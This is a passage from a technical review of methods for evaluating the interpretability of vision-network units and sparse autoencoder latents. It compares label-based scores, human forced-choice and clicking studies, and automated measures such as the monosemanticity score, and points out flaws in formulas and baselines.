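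The older count of units above 0.04 also changes which method wins on ResNet18. NMF has more passing units than directional clustering (372 to 364) but fewer distinct labels (194 to 222). With 512 directions, the network's own neurons also have more passing units than directional clustering (414 to 407) but fewer distinct labels (204 to 264).

A less prominent comparison, in the ablation study, complicates the paper's case for the new method. It tests a version that combines orthogonal decoding directions, as in the 2023 method, with the new loss term that uses the network's predictions. On EfficientNet, this version reached an S¹ of 52.94 and an S² of 16.38, beating PCA on both. Compared with the non-orthogonal version, its S¹ was higher, its S² was nearly the same, and its precision was lower (0.68). On ResNet18, its S¹ was again higher (54.56), but its S² was only 26.06. Dropping orthogonality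 therefore raised precision and, on ResNet18, variety, but lowered S¹ on both networks.

Directional clustering's advantage over the baselines also varied between networks. On Inception-v3, with 1,792 directions, it had an S¹ of 210.44 against 72.86 for NMF. On VGG16 the two methods were close in precision, and with 384 directions NMF had a slightly higher S² (9.70 against 9.39). The ranges the paper prints beside precision and recall are the spread across detectors, not across repeated runs, so they can't show whether a small difference would persist after retraining.

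On EfficientNet, directional clustering has higher average precision, recall and F1 than PCA, but PCA has the higher mean IoU (0.038 against 0.028). If F1 and IoU came from the same counts, IoU would equal F1/(2 − F1), and an average F1 of 0.28 would imply an average IoU of at least 0.16. The counts evidently differ, since F1 is computed over patches and IoU over pixels, and the averages may also cover different sets of units. Anyone repeating the comparison should compute every score on the same units and report how many have an IoU near zero.

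### Comparing with directions learned from labels

A score such as an S² of 37 is hard to interpret unless we know what scores are achievable. For ResNet18, Doumanoglou and colleagues used Broden's labels to train one linear classifier for each concept their method had found, and compared these classifiers with the constrained variant's 512 directions. They also tried two ways to improve the detectors. One was to combine all detectors with the same label into one that fires when any of them does. The other was to keep the directions but use the labels to choose better thresholds.

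| Detectors | Precision | Recall | Average precision | S¹ | S² | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from labels | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 54.71 | 54.71 | 0.20 |
| Directional clustering | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 50.29 | 36.99 | 0.10 |
| Same labels combined | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 30.77 | 30.77 | 0.11 |
| Thresholds tuned | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.47 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

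On average, a supervised detector overlaps with its label twice as well as one from directional clustering. The two sets nearly tie in S¹ because the score sums 512 IoUs for directional clustering and only about 270 for the supervised set. Their precision is almost the same, so the unsupervised detectors are usually right when they fire but miss most of the concept.

The researchers attribute the low recall to their strict sparsity objective. This explains much of the gap, since tuning the thresholds raised F1 from 0.29 to 0.49, about half of the way to the supervised score of 0.68. But the directions themselves also follow the labels less closely than the supervised ones do. Their average precision, which measures how well the readings rank patches with the concept above those without it and doesn't depend on the threshold, is 0.47, against 0.77 for the supervised directions.

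Combining detectors also raised recall from 0.20 to 0.35, which suggests that several units with the same label each cover part of a concept. But it lowered S² from 36.99 to 30.77, so overall, a label's best single detector overlapped with it better than all of its detectors combined, because the extra units added more mistakes than correct pixels.

The comparison favours the unsupervised method in one respect, because the supervised detectors cover only labels that the method had already found. Concepts it missed therefore don't count against it.

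Planting a concept in the images lets an evaluator compare a discovered direction with the concept's own direction. Doumanoglou and colleagues trained a small network to recognise three chess pieces and stamped the word "rook" on half of the training images of rooks. One of six discovered detectors located the stamp with an IoU of 0.85. The cosine between its encoding direction and the difference of average activations with and without the stamp was 0.99. The agreement is close, but the stamp was a conspicuous mark in a fixed corner of the image, and they don't report how the method performed with a number of directions other than six.

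### How labels mislead

If a network has a direction for "wet surface" but the dataset has no such label, the direction either fails the test or gets the label of something that is often wet. The score then counts a real, recognisable concept as an error. Doumanoglou and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the test against unsupervised methods, which is partly why they also measured how similar a detector's top image regions are in another model's embedding space.

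Labels can also be too coarse, as with the rabbit's ears in the collage test. If ears made up only 3% of the pixels marked "rabbit", a unit that detected them perfectly would have an IoU of 0.03 and fail. On ResNet18, 236 of the constrained variant's 407 passing units had scene labels such as "baseball stadium". Broden gives a scene label to the whole image, so a unit that marks only the batter's box would look like a stadium detector with poor recall.

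A richer vocabulary helps up to a point. The 2023 paper describes work by Mu and colleagues, who labelled neurons with logical combinations such as "blue and not water". Such combinations quickly increase the number of candidate names, and with more candidates, the best one will fit better by luck, so held-out images become even more important.

The label with the highest IoU can be wrong even when the dataset includes the right one. Suppose a unit fires on 1,000 pixels, all of them snow, in a dataset with 3,500 snow pixels. Its IoU with "snow" is 1,000/3,500, or 0.29. If 700 of those pixels lie in ski-slope scenes, which cover 2,000 pixels, its IoU with "ski slope" is 700/2,300, or 0.30. The unit is named "ski slope" although every pixel it marks is snow, because IoU tends to be higher for labels that cover about as many pixels as the unit does.

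Held-out images from the same dataset won't reveal this error, because snow and ski slopes occur together there too. To catch it, an evaluator should list the runner-up label and its precision for every unit, then look at images that contain one of the two concepts without the other.

Differences in firing rate can also distort comparisons between methods. On EfficientNet, a typical PCA detector fires on 2.2% of patches (24.7/1,120) and a directional-clustering detector on 0.14%. Firing often makes it easier to overlap with common labels, while firing rarely makes it easier to reach high precision. Directional clustering also trains for something close to low redundancy, and another of its loss terms encourages high coverage by penalising detectors that fire too rarely. Its good redundancy and coverage scores show that its training worked, but they are weak evidence that its directions are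 more interpretable.

A fairer test would give every method the same firing rate, or use average precision, which needs no threshold. By average precision, directional clustering still beats PCA on EfficientNet (0.39 against 0.19) and NMF on ResNet18 (0.53 against 0.43), but not NMF on VGG16 (0.30 against 0.31). I trust these figures more than the precision scores, though they still depend on the label each unit received.

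### Supervised directions as a partial reference

SAEs usually have far more latents than a dataset has labels, so we shouldn't expect every latent to match a label. Rocchi and colleagues ask whether a few latents together can reproduce the directions that a supervised model learned. Their reference is a concept bottleneck model, which predicts labelled concepts from the activations and then predicts the image's class from those concepts alone. The weights that predict each concept give one reference direction.

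The main idea is containment. For each reference direction **v**, they look for non-negative amounts **α** that minimise

‖**v** − **αD**‖² + λ × (sum of the amounts),

where the rows of **D** are the SAE's directions and λ sets the penalty that keeps the combination sparse. The score is the squared length of all the rebuilt directions divided by that of the originals. A value near 1 means that the dictionary can reproduce the supervised directions, and latents that stand for other concepts do no harm. Rocchi and colleagues call this score coverage, but it is unrelated to the share of patches on which detectors fire.

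They tested the score by comparing trained TopK SAEs with untrained ones. For DINOv2 activations on ImageNet, the results were:

| Score | Trained SAE | Untrained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| Supervised concept activations predicted from latents (*R*²) | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| Agreement on the most active concepts per image (F1) | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Similarity of best-matching directions and activations | 0.35 | 0.16 |

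The untrained SAE scores highest on containment by a large margin, for a geometric reason. In a plane, non-negative combinations of three directions 120° apart can produce any vector, whatever the directions represent. In higher dimensions, random directions have an even chance of doing the same when there are twice as many directions as dimensions, as there are here, by a classical theorem. The sparsity penalty keeps the score below 1.

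This result makes the paper's ranking of SAE types harder to accept. Rocchi and colleagues say standard and JumpReLU SAEs have better containment, but on DINOv2 activations for bird photographs, both scored 0.75 and an untrained TopK SAE scored 0.74. The *R*² of the standard and JumpReLU SAEs is better evidence for the ranking, at about 0.94 against 0.77.

The other scores also have gaps, and Rocchi and colleagues prove several of them with small examples. Two directions 60° on either side of a supervised one add up to it, so containment is perfect even though each has a cosine of only 0.5 with it. *R*² can be perfect even when no single latent matches a concept. Suppose there are 100 independent concepts, each present half the time, and each latent adds up all 100 but counts a different one twice. A linear map can recover every concept from the latents, but the highest correlation between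 any latent and any concept is only 0.20.

*R*² also needs to be measured on held-out images. On the bird dataset, SAEs with 8,192 latents reached an *R*² of 1.0000 for ResNet-50 at several sparsity levels. The dataset has only about 6,000 training images, and a regression with more inputs than images can fit almost anything, so the perfect score is probably weak evidence about the latents.

The similarity score averages each latent's best match over all latents. Latents that represent real but unlabelled concepts therefore lower the score, even though the containment idea was meant to allow for them. The score also compares the bottleneck model's weights, which are decoding directions, with the SAE's encoding directions. In the earlier example with an oblique distractor, the correct pair had a cosine of 0.60, so an SAE could recover a concept exactly and still look poorly aligned. Comparing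 the activations of latents and supervised concepts avoids this mismatch.

The way the researchers prepared the labels also limits the reference. They replaced each image's concept labels with the majority value for its class, so "white wing" has the same value for every photograph of a species. A direction that responds to white-winged species therefore fits the labels as well as one that responds to white wings. For ImageNet, a vision-language model, rather than human annotators, produced the 3,545 concept labels. Rocchi and colleagues describe a high score as agreement with one particular set of concepts, not as proof that the SAE found the right ones. It would be a clear warning if a trained SAE did no better than an untrained one on *R*² and activation similarity, but a good score shows only that the labelled concepts can be read from the SAE's latents.

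### Labels as stored human judgement

Doumanoglou and colleagues used labels instead of the human ratings common in earlier work, which they consider subjective. They argue that their evaluation captures human judgement implicitly. Their case has some merit, because people decided which pixels show sky and which show road, every method is scored against the same labels, and another laboratory can repeat the scoring without recruiting raters.

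But the annotators judged photographs and were not asked about directions. Their labels can show that a unit agrees with a category they were given, but not whether people would see what a unit's top images have in common when no category describes it, as with the "wet surface" direction. Nor can the labels show whether people would name a unit "ski slope" when it marks only snow.

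## Asking people what a direction responds to

An evaluator can ask people whether they see what a unit's top images have in common. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) treats human judgement as the standard for interpretability. It argues that nobody can state necessary and sufficient conditions for many everyday categories, so whether a unit is interpretable has to be determined empirically from people's judgements.

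Researchers have used five kinds of task:

| Task | What the participant does | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | judges whether the top images make sense | how clear the unit seems |
| Naming | says what the top images share | whether people settle on the same name |
| Forced choice | picks which of two new images activates the unit | whether people can tell strong activation from weak |
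| Clicking | points to where the unit responds in a new image | whether people can predict the location |
| Free description | describes the unit in a sentence | whether the description fits the top images |

Ratings are the easiest to collect. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students looked at images illustrating each unit and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it was interpretable. No answer can be wrong, so ratings measure only participants' impressions. If participants name the concept instead, an evaluator can check their answers against the correct one on synthetic data, as in Yeh and colleagues' test with 20 students, but on a real network can only check whether participants agree with each other. One remedy would be to ask participants which new images the name fits and compare their answers with the unit's activations.

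### The forced-choice test

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the forced-choice design. In each trial, one side of the screen shows nine images that strongly activate a unit, and the other side shows nine that activate it least. Two new images appear in the middle, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and the participant picks the one that activates the unit strongly. A participant who guesses will be right 50% of the time on average.

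With photographs as examples, ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time. They scored 82% with synthetic images optimised to activate the unit, and close to chance with no examples. A second experiment, with 23 participants, found no significant difference between experts and lay people. Accuracy in that experiment was 91% with nine photographs of each kind, but only 73% with a single strongly activating one.

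In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) gave participants a harder task. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, covered a square in a different place on each, and asked which copy still activated the unit more. Participants scored 66% to 68% with examples and 60% without. Always choosing the copy that hid less of the main object would have scored 63%. The examples therefore raised scores by only 6 to 8 percentage points, although a comparison with chance (50%) would suggest 16 to 18.

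Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, applied the original design to nine networks. They tested 767 neurons, about 84 per network, and collected 30 responses per neuron. With photographs as examples, participants answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network, and none of the newer or larger networks did better than GoogLeNet, the oldest.

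Those scores describe only the extremes of a neuron's range. For two of the networks, the researchers took the new images from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top, and accuracy dropped sharply. An image at the 99th percentile still activates the neuron strongly, but about 12,800 of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images activate it more.

### What people score when the examples are useless

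In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested whether forced choice measures understanding. They kept the least activating images but replaced the nine strongly activating ones with images from the middle of the neuron's ranking, which carry almost no information about what the neuron responds to. If the task measured only understanding, participants should have scored 50%.

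On ResNet-50, 62 participants scored 60.0% over 2,480 trials (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%). On ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, 46 participants scored 53.6% over 1,840 trials (95% confidence interval 51.3% to 55.9%).

The likely explanation is that participants rule out the image that resembles the least activating ones. Suppose the least activating images all show corn. One of the two new images probably shows corn too, because it comes from the same end of the ranking. A participant can rule it out and choose the other without knowing what the neuron responds to. If people can do this in a share *q* of trials and guess in the rest, their accuracy is *q* + (1 − *q*)/2. That makes *q* 20% for ResNet-50 and about 7% for ViT-B/32. The shortcut works best when a network's least activating images look alike, so its effect can differ between networks.

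The original study contained signs of this. Three participants told Borowski and colleagues that the least activating images had played an important role in their decisions, and the researchers wrote that they were often surprised when people found the right answer. Their condition without examples couldn't reveal the shortcut because it also removed the least activating images.

The published scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Subtracting each network's baseline reverses the order, leaving 23.0 points for ResNet-50 and 26.4 for ViT-B/32. However, a higher baseline leaves less room for improvement. The usual correction for guessing divides the remaining points by that room, which gives (83 − 60)/(100 − 60) = 0.575 for ResNet-50 and (80 − 53.6)/(100 − 53.6) = 0.569 for ViT-B/32. On this scale the two networks are about equal. I think the original three-point gap means little,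 and the reversal doesn't show that ViT-B/32 is more interpretable. The control also weakens the 2023 finding that the nine networks hardly differ, since unequal baselines could hide real differences.

Testing single neurons was another limitation, because superposition makes many of them polysemantic. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) used forced-choice experiments with 481 people to compare neurons with directions found by NMF. For each neuron, the researchers ran NMF on the activations of its 300 top images and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. People did better with the NMF directions, especially in deeper layers. ResNet50 was more interpretable than VGG16 only when the researchers used these directions.

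The design may favour NMF somewhat. The researchers ranked images for each NMF direction within a pool of 2,900, of which 2,500 were the neuron's top images. Images that activate both the neuron and the direction are more likely to look alike than images that activate only one of them.

### Clicking and describing

Colin and colleagues propose a replacement that has no second image to eliminate. They trained a TopK SAE on the last or second-to-last layer of each of six vision transformers, with ten latents per dimension. To compare latents with similar roles in different networks, they chose one photograph from each of 559 broad ImageNet categories. For each photograph, they kept the three latents that mattered most to a linear classifier's prediction, excluding any that fired on more than 10% of patches. This gave 1,677 trials per network, covering between 545 and 1,305 different latents.

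Participants saw a synthetic image that activates a latent, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and a heatmap for each photograph. The heatmaps came from RISE, which repeatedly hides random parts of an image to estimate how much each part contributes to the activation.

**Localizability** measures whether people can predict where the latent responds. The participant clicks on a new image, and the researchers look up the clicked point in that image's heatmap. Let *p* be the share of pixels whose value is no higher than the clicked one, and *m* the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score is

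*s* = 0.5 × *p*/*m* if *p* is below *m*,

*s* = 0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) otherwise.

Suppose the average lies at percentile 0.70 and a participant clicks on a point at 0.85. The click is halfway between the average and the maximum, so the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.30 = 0.75. A click at percentile 0.35 would score 0.25.

**Semanticity** measures whether people can say what the latent represents. Participants write a short description and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The description's plausibility is its average cosine similarity to small squares cut from the nine photographs, each centered on the heatmap's peak. The similarity is computed with CLIP, a network that maps images and text into one space. Descriptions paired with the wrong latent have an average plausibility of 0.19. Agreement is the average cosine similarity between different people's descriptions of the same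 latent, after a language model turns them into vectors.

The study recruited about 440 people and analysed roughly 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed its quality checks.

### What six networks scored

The table gives each network's median for the three interpretability scores, with localizability multiplied by 100, and its average confidence rating:

| Network | Trained on | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
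|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | class labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | class labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The last four are foundation models, which researchers train on large general collections of images and reuse for many tasks. ViT-B, the supervised network of about the same size, beat all four on localizability, plausibility and agreement. The raw differences in plausibility are small, but they are proportionally larger when measured from the chance level of 0.19, which ViT-B exceeds by 0.083 and SigLIP by 0.063.

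DINOv2 received the highest confidence ratings, although it came last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. People evidently felt that they understood its latents when they often didn't, so studies that only ask participants whether a unit seems interpretable may mislead. However, the highest and lowest average confidence ratings differed by only 0.3 points on a five-point scale.

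Colin and colleagues then looked for properties that predict the scores. The best was locality, meaning how far a latent's heatmap concentrates on a few pixels. They measured it with the Hoyer index,

*H* = (√*n* − *a*/*b*) / (√*n* − 1),

where *n* is the number of pixels, *a* the sum of their values and *b* the square root of the sum of their squares. It is 0 when all pixels are equal and 1 when a single pixel has all the activation. On a 14 × 14 grid with 49 equally active cells and the rest at zero, it is (14 − 7)/13, or 0.54, whether the active cells form one block or lie scattered. Across the six networks, locality had a correlation of 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement.

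The other predictor was how well a network's similarity judgements match people's across broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Its correlations with the three scores were 0.84 to 0.85. Neither agreement with people on finer distinctions, such as between two species of butterfly, nor accuracy on ImageNet predicted interpretability.

### How far the scores depend on the heatmaps

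The heatmap stands in for the truth about where a latent responds, but it is itself an estimate. Colin and colleagues therefore scored the same clicks again with heatmaps from HSIC, another method that perturbs the image:

| Network | Localizability with RISE | Localizability with HSIC |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 |
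| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 |

They conclude that the broad order holds. ViT-B stays on top, but its lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S falls from second place to fourth. The finding that DINOv2 and SigLIP trail the others is solid, but the advantage of supervised training over all four foundation models depends much more on the choice of heatmap.

The study also uses RISE heatmaps to teach participants, score their clicks, compute the locality index and produce the squares for CLIP. If RISE produced blurry heatmaps for one network, that network would look less local, its latents would be harder to learn, and its scores would probably fall. Some of the correlation between locality and interpretability could arise this way. A further check would be to score clicks against the latent's own activation on each patch, which the SAE supplies directly. These activations aren't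 a perfect ground truth either, because a transformer mixes information between patches, so a latent can fire on one patch because of something in another.

Under this scoring formula, the expected score for random clicking still varies between heatmaps. A click at a random point is equally likely to have any *p* between 0 and 1, so its expected score is 0.75 − 0.5*m*. This is 0.5 only if the average lies at the median, and it falls to 0.40 with the average at percentile 0.70 and 0.30 at 0.90. A few very high values pull the average up to a high percentile, so random clicking tends to score worst on the most concentrated heatmaps. This works against local latents, so it can't explain why they scored well.

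However, people tend to click on the main object rather than at random, and latents that matter for classifying a photograph probably often respond to that object. A participant who ignored the illustrations might therefore score well above 0.5, just as the simple object rule beat 50% in the covered-square test. Repeating the control with uninformative illustrations would test this. Colin and colleagues ran that control on the forced-choice task but don't report one for their own clicking task.

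### CLIP as a judge of descriptions

CLIP scores only how well a description fits the squares, without access to the latent, so a wrong name can score as high as the right one if it fits them equally well. Zimmermann and colleagues describe the underlying problem using a unit that detects feathers. Its top images would mostly show birds, including their beaks and claws, so many people would agree on "bird", which is plausible but wrong. Using small squares reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In one example, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" scored the same on whole images, but the more specific description scored higher on the squares.

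CLIP is also one of the six networks under test, so its scores could be biased in its own favour. Colin and colleagues repeated the scoring with six other models that relate images to text. ViT-B scored higher than the four foundation models every time, and SigLIP came last even when a version of SigLIP did the scoring. The order in between was less stable. CLIP's latents had the highest plausibility of the four foundation models when CLIP did the scoring, but they scored well below those of DINOv2 and DINOv3 when another model, BLIP, did it.

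### Why six networks can't settle the causes

The study has thousands of responses but only six networks, so it has only six data points for explaining why networks differ. Colin and colleagues list this among their limitations, yet they also call interpretability "orthogonal" to task performance. The correlation between localizability and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.93 to 0.54, so the data are compatible with a strong trade-off. The correlation between plausibility and performance at segmentation (labelling every pixel) was −0.77, nearly as strong as some of the correlations that Colin and colleagues treat as predictive.

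The correlations it does count are also less certain than they look. The study labels them as rank correlations, which compare only the order of the networks. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a short report by Colin, Oliver and Serre on the clicking experiment, gives each network's figures. These show that the reported 0.84 between localizability and broad similarity judgements is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. The rank correlation is 0.77, with a *p*-value of about 0.10 instead of 0.036. The 0.91 for locality can't be a rank correlation either, because with six networks and no ties, no value between 0.89 and 0.94 is possible.

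The researchers also tested eleven properties against three scores each, so some apparent relationships could be due to chance. Locality is a plausible explanation because a concentrated heatmap gives people something definite to look for, but a convincing test would train two networks that differ only in whether the training objective encourages locality.

The study sensibly selects latents by their importance to a prediction, but the prediction is always an ImageNet class. The two networks trained on class labels may do well partly because the study tests all six networks on the kind of task that suits these two. The foundation models also learned things that help with other tasks, and their latents for those may be easier or harder to understand. The results therefore describe latents that are useful for classifying ImageNet photographs. An evaluator who wants to know about a whole dictionary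 should draw latents at random.

### Choices for a new study

An evaluator has to decide whether to test many units or to collect many responses for each. For comparing methods or networks, more units are better. If units differ with standard deviation σ, single responses to the same unit vary with standard deviation τ, and the study has *U* units with *R* responses each, the variance of the average score is about

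σ²/*U* + τ²/(*UR*).

If the total number of responses is fixed, only the first term can change, and it is smallest with one response per unit. For example, in a forced-choice study with 2,520 responses, an average accuracy of 80% and a standard deviation of 15 points between units, testing 84 units 30 times each gives a standard error of about 1.8 points, while testing 2,520 units once each gives 0.8 points.

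Colin and colleagues reached the same decision from a pilot with 80 neurons, in which the averages of random subsets of 60 came within about 0.006 of the full average. That figure probably understates the error, because the subsets came from the same 80 neurons as the full average. For a network with thousands of units, the error would be about twice as large.

An evaluator can learn almost nothing about a single unit from one response. Testing whether a particular "snow" direction makes sense to people requires several responses to that direction, and even thirty leave a standard error of about 7 percentage points at 80% accuracy. Some published checks are much smaller. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) used 15 people to validate one set of labels and six to audit another. Even if all six accept a label, the share of all people who would accept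 it could be as low as 61%, at 95% confidence.

Quality checks can remove a large part of the data. Zimmermann and colleagues collected 133,310 trials in their 2023 study and kept 76,000. They excluded people who failed obvious test trials, finished implausibly fast or slowly, or nearly always chose the image in the same position. Colin and colleagues excluded only about one participant in seven. An evaluator should fix the exclusion rules before seeing any results, because choosing them afterwards could change which method scores best.

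Cost limits how many units a study can test. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. The people recruited for the study of six transformers received $2.95 each, or about $1,300 in total before platform fees. That study was cheaper mainly because it tested only a sample of latents and didn't collect 30 responses for each.

The new images should also cover more than the top of the activation range. If a "dog" latent doesn't activate on dalmatians, the images that activate it most still all show dogs, so participants will find it easy to understand. An evaluator could reveal such exceptions by asking people to predict activations for images from the middle of the range and for images that fit the description but don't activate the latent.

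### What human agreement leaves open

People can easily understand a direction that the network doesn't have, such as the "winter forest" direction from the first section, and their clicks and descriptions would agree.

The transformer study contains evidence that human scores don't detect such errors. Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE on each network from a different random start and counted a latent as stable if its cosine similarity with some latent in the second dictionary was above 0.5. Only about half of the latents for CLIP and DINOv3 passed this lenient test. Leaving out the unstable latents lowered localizability from 79.6 to 79.1 for DINOv3 and from 79.7 to 76.4 for CLIP, so people found the unstable latents at least as easy to locate as the stable ones. Some unstable latents may still be real, since two dictionaries can find different parts of a larger set of concepts.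 But if human scores identified the network's own directions, the stable latents should score higher.

*From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) recounts an older result with word vectors that suggests the same. Murphy and colleagues factorised word statistics once with a standard method related to PCA and once with sparse, non-negative amounts. Both versions predicted human behaviour and brain activity about equally well, but the first scored 46% on a test of interpretability and the second scored 92%. Two descriptions can therefore predict almost equally well but differ greatly in how easily people can interpret them.

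Human studies also test only the decoding direction of a concept, not its encoding direction, because participants see images ranked by the unit's readings. Replacing only the matching encoding direction with a random vector would leave the score of every click and description unchanged.

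## Replacing people with automated interpretability scores

Collecting 30 human responses for every latent in an SAE with 12,288 latents would take about 370,000 responses. Automated scores can cover a whole dictionary because they replace the participants with another model. Similarity scores use that model to measure how similar the images that activate a unit are. Explanation scores measure how well a language model can predict a unit's activations from a written description.

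### A machine that takes the forced-choice test

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the forced-choice test directly. Call the strongly activating examples *E*⁺, the weakly activating ones *E*⁻, and the two new images *q*⁺ and *q*⁻. DreamSim, a similarity model that its developers tuned on people's judgements of image pairs, gives the average similarity *s* between a new image and a set of examples. The machine's margin for the right answer is

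[*s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁻)] − [*s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁻)].

A logistic function turns the margin into a probability of choosing correctly, and the score averages this probability over 20 tasks.

The score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy on the neurons that people had already judged. Noise in the human data would limit even a perfect predictor to about 0.82. The researchers then used the score to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks. When 236 participants took the test on these units, the correlation was 0.85. Few automated scores have passed a test on units chosen in advance. The researchers also scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks and found that networks that were better at classification tended to have less interpretable units.

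However, the automated score can depend on the same shortcut as people's answers. Suppose the strongly activating examples are uninformative, so both new images resemble them equally. Two terms cancel, and the margin becomes *s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁻) − *s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁻). This is positive if the weakly activating new image resembles the weakly activating examples more than the strongly activating new image does. The score therefore predicts human accuracy on the forced-choice task, including correct answers that people give without understanding the unit.

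### The monosemanticity score

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, designed a score for vision SAEs that needs no weakly activating examples. They rescale a unit's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, and write *a*ᵢ for the result on image *i*. A separate judge model, usually DINOv2, embeds the images, and *s*ᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of images *i* and *j*. The monosemanticity score (MS) is the average similarity, weighted by how strongly both images activate the unit:

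MS = Σ *a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ*s*ᵢⱼ / Σ *a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ,

where both sums run over all pairs of different images.

For example, suppose a latent fires on three of 100 images. Two show ski slopes, with activations of 1.0 and 0.8, and one shows a beach, with an activation of 0.5. The similarity is 0.9 between the two slopes, 0.3 between the first slope and the beach, and 0.2 between the second slope and the beach. Each pair's weight is the product of its two activations, so the weights are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, and the score is (0.72 + 0.15 + 0.08)/1.7, or 0.56. An unweighted average would be 0.47.

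The formula printed in the paper has a different denominator, *N*(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of images. With that denominator, the example would score 0.0002, and every latent that fires rarely would score close to zero. The paper reports scores as high as 1.00, which the printed formula can't produce, so the researchers' code probably divides by the sum of the weights. Anyone who implements the score from the paper should check the denominator first.

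To validate the score, Pach and colleagues showed 71 people the top 16 images for each of two units and asked which set looked more similar and focused on the same thing. They collected three answers for each of 1,000 pairs of units. The majority answer agreed with the score 79% of the time overall, 56% of the time when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, and at least 93% of the time when they differed by more than 0.5.

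This is good evidence for large differences between units, but differences between dictionaries are usually small. For example, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with 3,072 latents each had average scores of 0.19 and 0.23. With so many latents, the gap isn't due to sampling noise, but the study doesn't show that people would notice it.

The table gives scores for the last layer of CLIP and for Matryoshka SAEs trained on it, with two different judge models:

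| Units | Average (DINOv2) | Worst to best (DINOv2) | Average (CLIP) | Worst to best (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 original neurons | 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
| SAE, 768 latents | 0.16 | 0.01 to 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.41 to 0.85 |
| SAE, 3,072 latents | 0.23 | −0.03 to 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.31 to 0.89 |
| SAE, 49,152 latents | 0.13 | −0.12 to 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.09 to 1.00 |

The average score is highest at 3,072 latents, but the paper's main comparison uses only the best latent in each dictionary, which makes the widest SAE look perfect. This favors wider SAEs because the maximum score tends to rise with the number of latents. In the widest SAE, a typical latent fires on only about 23 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. A latent that fired on only two nearly identical photographs would score close to 1, so a perfect score may mean only that the latent rarely fires. An evaluator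 can avoid this problem by requiring a minimum number of activating images.

The first row is also misleading. The original neurons' scores are nearly identical, with a standard deviation of 0.0002. A neuron in this layer takes positive and negative values on every image, so after rescaling, a typical image's activation is near the middle of the range and counts almost as much as any other, which makes the score close to the average similarity of the whole dataset. Even a neuron whose top images all showed koalas would score about 0.01. SAE latents may well be more monosemantic than neurons, but a fair comparison would require thresholding the neurons first so that they fire as rarely as the latents.

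### The judge model's idea of similarity

CLIP places all photographs fairly close together, so even unrelated images have a high cosine similarity. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) reports an average similarity between images of 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 (another model trained on images and text) and 0.07 for DINOv3. Monosemanticity scores computed with the three models followed the same order, with CLIP's always highest.

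A simple correction is to subtract the average similarity of all images from the score, then divide by one minus that average. For the SAE with 3,072 latents, this gives (0.23 − 0.01)/0.99, or 0.22, with DINOv2 and (0.62 − 0.48)/0.52, or 0.27, with CLIP, so most of the gap between the two encoders disappears. Scores from the two encoders also matched people's judgments about equally often in Pach and colleagues' study, so the choice of encoder affects the level of the scores more than the order of the units. Without the correction, a reader who doesn't know that chance is 0.48 for CLIP may think a score of 0.54 is good.

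The same caution applies to the measure in Doumanoglou and colleagues' 2025 study, which uses distances between the CLIP embeddings of the image regions that activate a detector. Comparing regions rather than whole images is an advantage for directions found in patch embeddings. For example, if a latent responds to branches behind many kinds of bird, the regions look alike even though the whole photographs may differ greatly.

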